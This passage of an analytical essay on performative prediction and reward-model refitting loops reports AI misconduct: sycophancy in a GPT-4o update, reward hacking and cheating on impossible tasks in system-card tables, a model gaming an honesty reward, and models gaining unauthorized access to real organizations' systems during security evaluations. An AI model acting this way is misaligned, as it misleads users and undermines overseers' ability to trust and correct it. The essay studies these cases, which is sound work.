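Results were clearer in simpler challenges, where Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people a payment for a single behaviour, such as sending texts. Each extra US cent per text raised the number sent by about 24.5 a week, but each extra cent per weekend call to someone outside the person's contacts added only 1.2 calls. Their final estimates of people's costs imply about 29 texts for each cent of payment, compared with 1.7 outgoing calls. The payment rates are the rule's parameters, so these slopes measure how far the data move per unit change in θ. Because ε is a worst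 case, the most easily changed behaviour determines it.

These estimates assume that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, which makes the response linear. The payments also rose gradually with the score, so even a perfect optimizer would have had no cutoff to aim for. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the size of a smooth human response, but not about whether people change their behaviour abruptly when a rule has a cutoff.

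### A cutoff that triggers help

In Wisconsin, the response to students' scores came mainly from the public schools. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled students below a cutoff as high risk. Schools could then offer those students tutoring or counselling. Such predictions tend to be self-defeating, because students predicted to drop out get more help.

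*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students just below the cutoff with students just above it. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the study could not rule out that the label had no effect. Farina and Perdomo nonetheless cite this result as a discontinuous jump. It is also hard to know what schools did with the label, because the state gave them no rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record their interventions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

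Even if the jump is real, the sensitivity to the cutoff is probably small. About 1 per cent of students had scores within 0.01 of it, on either side, so raising the cutoff by 0.01 would give a new label to about half a per cent of students. If the new label raised each of these students' chances of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the overall graduation rate would rise by about 0.02 percentage points.

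The loop was also slow. The state retrained its models every year, but only on students old enough to have graduated. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Any effect a model had on students therefore took at least five years to reach a later model's training data.

### Comparing pairs of deployments

To estimate ε, a designer can deploy two versions of a rule, measure how far the data shift between them, and divide by the distance between their parameters:

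W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose a lender's rule penalizes open credit lines with weight θ, and applicants respond by closing some. The lender tries three weights, and applicants average 4.00 open lines at θ = 1.0, 3.90 at θ = 1.2 and 3.60 at θ = 1.3. If all applicants shift by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance is the change in that average.

| Weights compared | Shift in the data | Change in θ | Ratio |
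|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The largest observed ratio is 3, so ε is at least 3. It could be far higher, because ε is the largest ratio over all pairs, including those the lender never tried. The entire drop between 1.2 and 1.3 might happen between 1.250 and 1.251, where the ratio would be 300. Widely spaced deployments can miss such steep changes because they only measure the average change across each gap.

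Such estimates can therefore rule out the convergence theorem but cannot confirm that it applies. If β/γ is 0.5, a ratio of 3 means that the contraction ratio ρ is at least 1.5, so the guarantee fails. If β/γ is 0.25, the same ratio means only that ρ is at least 0.75, so the theorem may or may not apply.

Testing closer pairs would help, but the lender would soon need far more applicants. Suppose the lender measures each shift with a standard error of 0.02. The ratio then has a standard error of 0.2 for weights 0.1 apart, but 20 for weights 0.001 apart. Restoring the original precision would take 10,000 times as many applicants. Sampling error can also inflate the largest of many ratios, so the lender has to allow for noise even to get a valid lower bound.

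### Removing outside trends

Some or all of the drop behind the ratio of 3 might have a cause other than the rule. Suppose a recession began while the lender was raising the weight from 1.2 to 1.3, and applicants in a comparison group, who stayed on the old rule, also closed 0.25 lines on average. The rule then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.30 drop, and the ratio falls from 3 to 0.5.

Randomly assigning different rules to different people at the same time makes this correction reliable, because a recession affects every group. Björkegren and colleagues randomized their payments this way and also adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given week.

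Randomization is less reliable when people influence one another. Applicants who learn the formula can pass it on to those who aren't supposed to know it. If only a few restaurants face a new ranking rule, they can gain customers at their neighbours' expense, but they couldn't all do so if the rule applied to everyone. A short trial can also miss slow responses because, as Björkegren and colleagues point out, people may find easier ways to manipulate their behaviour over time.

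### Many features and many parameters

The lender's example has one feature and one parameter. With more features, the Wasserstein distance becomes difficult to measure. Suppose two samples of 10,000 people come from the same population, with ten features spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person's closest match in the other sample is typically about 0.4 away, because 10,000 points fill ten-dimensional space sparsely. The estimated distance is therefore at least about 0.4, although the true distance is zero. Halving this error takes roughly 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as much data.

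A designer can avoid the problem by tracking a few summaries, such as the average of each feature. These are easy to measure, but the change in any one average can't exceed the Wasserstein distance, so it again gives only a lower bound. The averages can stay the same even when the distribution shifts.

Sensitivity is also easy to underestimate when a rule has many parameters. Suppose a rule has 10,000 weights, and raising any one of them by 1 moves a certain feature by 0.01. Testing the weights one at a time gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.01. But if the designer raises every weight by 0.01, the parameters move a Euclidean distance of 1 and the feature also moves by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Changing the weights in a random direction would usually miss this, because most of their effects would cancel.

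### Fitting a model of the response

Miller and colleagues propose deploying many randomly chosen proxies and fitting a model to the results, rather than comparing pairs. They assume that each data point equals a baseline value plus Mθ, where M is an unknown matrix, and estimate M by least squares. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which M can stretch a change in θ. In the example with 10,000 weights, this method would combine the small effects and find the correct value of 1. However, it needs at least as many different deployments as there are parameters, which is impossible for a large neural network.

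The estimate also depends on the response having the assumed form. In the step-shaped example, where the outcome falls from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches ½, ε is infinite. A straight line fitted to forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of −1.5, so the designer would conclude that ε is 1.5. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

An imperfect response model can still be useful for choosing a proxy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic (2024) about the excess loss of a proxy chosen with a fitted response model. Part of that loss comes from the model's wrong form and remains however much data is collected, while the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The alternative they compare it with assumes no particular form, but its error shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)) for d parameters. With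 ten parameters, a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data for the shrinking part of the first error and 100 billion times as much for the second. The alternative also requires a bound on ε in advance, so it cannot replace an estimate of ε.

Björkegren and colleagues used their fitted model to choose a formula that anticipates gaming. When participants could see the formulas, this formula had an average error of $4.31 across three prediction targets, compared with $4.93 for a standard formula. In a separate simulation where the researchers knew the true costs, the same approach reached a squared error of 1.94 without refitting. With ordinary refitting, the squared error started at 3,961, fell to 8.4 after two rounds and was still 1.96 after 1,000.

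Fitting a response model to past records is harder than fitting one to experimental data. If predictions are a fixed, continuous function of people's features, the records may not be enough to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that randomized predictions or discrete labels can help, as long as the institution records its predictions.

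In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) derive confidence intervals for the parameters of a fitted response model and for the proxy at each round of refitting. The intervals for the proxy have to account for earlier rounds, because an error in one proxy changes the data for the next. In a one-dimensional loop with slope 0.9 and equal sampling noise in every round, these inherited errors eventually make the interval about 2.3 times as wide as one that counts only the latest sample. Zhang and colleagues assume for these intervals that the response is smooth and that ρ is below 1, so their method cannot test whether a loop meets the convergence condition.

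### Performative power

A related measure, *performative power*, avoids the parameters. Hardt and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to measure how much a digital platform can influence its users. It is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with any action in a given set. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate it with online search, where experiments found that consistently ranking a top result lower can divert up to 66 per cent of its clicks. Under their assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from, Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

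Like the lender's ratio, this figure is a lower bound because another action might have a larger effect. It is also of little use for estimating ε, because performative power does not account for how much the firm had to change its model. A tiny change in the ranking formula can swap two search results with almost equal scores, which makes the ratio of effect to change enormous, but the same swap requires a large change if their scores are far apart.

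Performative power also measures changes in individuals, whereas ε measures changes in the distribution over the whole population. Suppose half of a platform's users switch from product A to product B and the other half switch from B to A. Performative power is high because every user has changed, but the overall distribution of purchases hasn't, so the Wasserstein distance is zero and refitting a proxy to the purchases alone would give the same result as before.

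### Warning of an exploit that nobody has found

None of these methods can detect an exploit that does not appear in the data. Two groups of loan applicants could behave identically at every weight up to 1.3, while in one group a trick that nobody has yet used becomes worthwhile at 1.31. Data from the tested weights would be the same for both groups, so no statistical method could distinguish them. Any upper limit on ε must therefore come from an assumption about what people are able to do and how much money or effort it takes.

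Even an exact measurement of the current slope can be misleading. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit at τ = 0.01, the exploit reached half of all answers when its score was 0.138 higher than the others. But when its score equals theirs, its share rises by only 0.0001 per unit of score, so a measurement at that point would suggest almost no response.

Looking for exploits directly is more promising. Before their main tests, Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the best ways of manipulating each behaviour, then discussed such methods with every participant. They also asked 177 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how participants would respond. The manipulation costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs but were generally too low. This error is cautious because it overstates how much people will game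 a rule. But the respondents were judging a list of known behaviours, so their accuracy does not show that they could have thought of a new one.

Unlike lenders and schools, developers of AI systems can run the optimizer before deployment instead of waiting for the public to respond. They can repeat the experiment proposed in the previous section with many pairs of reward models and look for abrupt changes in behaviour. This search can reveal exploits that no user has seen, but only those that the developer's trained policies can reach.

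## What AI developers' retraining record shows, and whether a worst-case bound matters

A developer can test a policy before release and still miss a large change in its behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, after its usual tests, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

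### A subtle update with a large effect

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had expected a "fairly subtle update". Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

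The exponential response formula shows how changes that look harmless separately can have a large joint effect. Suppose a sycophantic answer and an honest one are equally likely in the starting policy, and the sycophantic one scores 0.05 lower. Two changes to the reward each raise its relative score by 0.03. At τ = 0.01, the policy gives the sycophantic answer 0.7 per cent of the time before the changes, 12 per cent after either change alone and 73 per cent after both. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would not see that together they make the sycophantic answer score higher than the honest one.

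The episode fits this picture, but it doesn't give an estimate of ε. OpenAI has not said how much weight the new signal had, and the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. "Subtle" described the effect the company expected, not how far the reward moved.

The labels were also part of the problem. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and in its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The convergence question here assumes correct labels, but refitting on more of the same ratings could have reinforced the problem. OpenAI also did not find out whether further refitting would have converged, because it went back to the old model.

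In a later case, a reward's effect outlasted the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Responses with that personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. The mentions spread to answers without the personality, and many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained the same words.

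OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The convergence theorem doesn't account for this kind of delay, because its response map depends only on the current model. Correcting the proxy cannot immediately remove old behaviour that is already in the next model's training data.

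### Exploitation rates from one model to the next

Developers publish *system cards*, reports on the testing of a new model, and Anthropic's cards give exploitation rates for several generations of its Claude models. The table draws on Anthropic's card for Claude 4; *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview; and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An impossible task is one that no honest solution can pass.

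| Test | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems prone to exploitation, judged by a classifier | Sonnet 3.7: 44% | Sonnet 4: 4%; Opus 4: 9% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | Sonnet 3.7: 23% | Sonnet 4: 12%; Opus 4: 13% |
| Impossible coding tasks, Claude 4 card | Sonnet 3.7: 78% | Sonnet 4: 51%; Opus 4: 51% |
| The same tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | Sonnet 3.7: 80% | Sonnet 4: 7%; Opus 4: 19% |
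| Impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview card | Opus 4.6: 45% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same test, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same test, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Rewarded cheating while training on coding tasks | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12–0.44% | Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% |

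The later models exploit less in every row, but the rows do not form a single series. With an instruction not to cheat, Opus 4 exploited 19 per cent of one set of impossible tasks and Opus 4.6 exploited 37.5 per cent of another. Either the model or the tasks could account for the rise. (The figure for Opus 4 is itself a correction: Anthropic first reported 5 per cent.)

The top row probably overstates how well the repair worked. Anthropic chose those problems because Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to game them, so a later model without that habit would do well on them even if it had found new exploits elsewhere. The size of the improvement also depends on how gaming is judged. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the rate fell elevenfold according to the classifier but only by about half according to the hidden tests.

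Differences between tests can be larger than any of these differences between models. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring more than 43 times as often on one suite of tasks as on another. On one task it eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that the gap between suites may exist because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first suite, and perhaps also because that suite's tasks were harder.

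The last row of the table shows that Mythos 5.1 rarely earned reward by cheating. But on the environments it shared with other recent models, Anthropic's classifier still flagged attempts in roughly 20 per cent of episodes, compared with up to about 28 per cent for the other models. Rewarded cheating may therefore have dropped more because environments stopped rewarding attempts than because the model made fewer of them.

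Exploits also turned up in the environments where Mythos 5.1 had learned to operate a computer. Anthropic audited these environments and found that around half either encouraged exploitation or allowed it. Staff had checked them against older, weaker models, which could not find some of the exploits, and had not rechecked the older environments when their methods improved. In a new test on unfamiliar computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 exploited the reward about 15 per cent of the time. Anthropic removed the affected environments from future runs, so it can test this fix only on later models.

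*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed evidence from other developers' models on whether more capable models exploit more often. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports far more exploitation by newer models, though GPT models are a partial exception. When Cursor tightened its test conditions, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91 to 82 per cent. *SpecBench*, a set of long coding tasks, showed less exploitation by more capable models.

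Rogero also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI closed the weaknesses that models in training had been exploiting in an internal system and then continued training. Within days, the models found another way to misuse the same system.

On the whole, repairs have held where developers kept testing for the old exploit, and new exploits have appeared in places the tests did not cover. This pattern resembles the Go experiments more than a cycle. It is weak evidence about ρ either way, because the base model, the training tasks and the monitoring all changed along with the proxy.

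### Worst cases and the path a loop takes

A developer has good reasons to doubt that the convergence bound matters in practice. The bound describes the worst case, and the problems on which refitting fails above it may be very different from a reward model's. In the bank simulation, refitting converged even far above the bound. This argument would be much weaker if refitting on ordinary data usually failed to converge once the measured ρ exceeded 1. No developer's report cited here gives a value of ρ, so the retraining record isn't yet evidence for or against the argument.

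Sensitivity along the training path may also be far below the worst case if that path stays away from ties. Evidence against this would be two nearly identical reward models, both close to ones the developer has used, that produce very different policies. The GPT-4o update is close to such a case, since OpenAI thought it was making a routine change. This one case suggests that real training can pass through regions where small changes in reward cause large changes in policy, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

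Even a record of smooth updates would not settle the matter quickly. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each update had an independent 10 per cent chance of a sharp jump, all five would still go smoothly 59 per cent of the time.

Past successes also came with weaker optimizers, and a more capable policy can find exploits its predecessors missed, as happened in Anthropic's computer-use environments. If more capable models exploited unrepaired environments less, that would be strong evidence against this objection. The *SpecBench* result is some evidence against it. Mythos 5.1's low rate of rewarded cheating might also count if Anthropic had not been repairing its environments in the meantime.

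The record is also harder to interpret because companies write about the models they release and seldom about the training runs they abandon. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does report that in February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. But Anthropic wrote that post in response to security incidents, and readers cannot tell how many similar episodes went unreported.

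A complete log of training runs, including abandoned ones, would answer the objection if failures were no more common there than in the published reports. The published reports could be biased in either direction. Failed runs may stay private, which would make failures look rarer than they are, but nobody publishes an analysis of an update in which nothing happened, and that makes failures look more common.

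### People between the rounds

Perhaps the best reason to set the bound aside is that developers inspect each model, discard bad ones and change the training data between refits. Even crude inspection can keep an otherwise divergent loop under control.

In the earlier loop with response 1 − 1.5θ, each refit swings wider around the stable point at 0.4. Suppose a reviewer accepts any refit that moves θ by 0.5 or less and otherwise allows only half the move. Errors of up to 0.2 still grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, but when an error is larger, the reviewer halves the move and the next error is a quarter of the size. Starting from 0, the next five proxies are 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, 0.34 and 0.48. They never settle, but after the first round they are always within 0.3 of the stable point.

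The reviewer in this example sees every large move and reacts at once. The case for human repair would fail if developers regularly noticed problems too late or could not keep up with them, and there is some evidence of both. OpenAI's reviewers let the sycophantic model through, and its fix for the goblins missed one generation of models. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 its staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that exploits and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could fix or filter them. Some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

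Anthropic then froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them, so people did catch up, but they had to stop the loop to do it.

To see what such repairs prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model took harmful actions to get high scores and behaved worse than any of the ordinary models Anthropic tested. The comparison supports repair but probably exaggerates its benefit, because all 80 environments had known flaws, whereas an unrepaired training mix would also contain many sound ones.

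None of this human work appears in the theorem, so a good record with human repair is evidence about the developers' judgement, not about refitting. This matters in practice if a company automates the repairs, or if models improve faster than people can inspect them. A strong policy that stayed stable through many rounds of automatic refitting would show that human help was never essential. Wolf and colleagues have made a start by running four rounds with a small policy.

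### What failure to converge costs

A developer wants acceptable behaviour in every round, and convergence is valuable only if it helps achieve that. A loop can behave acceptably while moving among good proxies, and it can fail to do so by settling on a proxy with a blind spot. The goblins were mostly harmless, and would have stayed so even if their frequency had kept rising and falling.

Sensitivity is a poor guide to this harm. Wahi points out that a small shift can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting behaviour, while a large shift can lead to behaviour that the evaluator still judges accurately. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating the judge's vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

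The claim that wandering is harmless would be wrong if the worst behaviour became more serious from one generation to the next, even while average rates fell. Rogero argues that exploitation is becoming more sophisticated. Averages like those in Anthropic's table could hide this, because a trivial shortcut and a dangerous one count equally in them.

Even a loop that people keep within bounds creates ongoing work and setbacks. Every new proxy can change the policy's behaviour, so earlier test results may no longer apply and the developer has to test the policy again. The discarded training, the month-long freeze and the withdrawn environments at Anthropic are setbacks of this sort. A company can tolerate them as long as it finds the problem before the model does lasting damage.

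Convergence matters more where errors cannot be undone. If each new proxy carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent over ten rounds and 39 per cent over fifty. A loop that converged after ten rounds would avoid most of that risk, provided that the stable proxy was safe and the optimizer did not improve. Average performance over the fifty rounds would look excellent whether or not the loop converged.

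Anthropic reports four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security evaluations, and says that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. It suspects that flawed training environments contributed, but doesn't consider them the only cause, and nothing suggests that a refitting loop had failed to converge. The incidents can help indicate how much harm a bad round of refitting could do, but not how often bad rounds occur.

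Irreversible errors would be much less of a worry if developers consistently caught bad rounds before release or could easily repair the damage afterwards. The GPT-4o episode only partly meets this standard. OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, but by then users had received advice from the new one.
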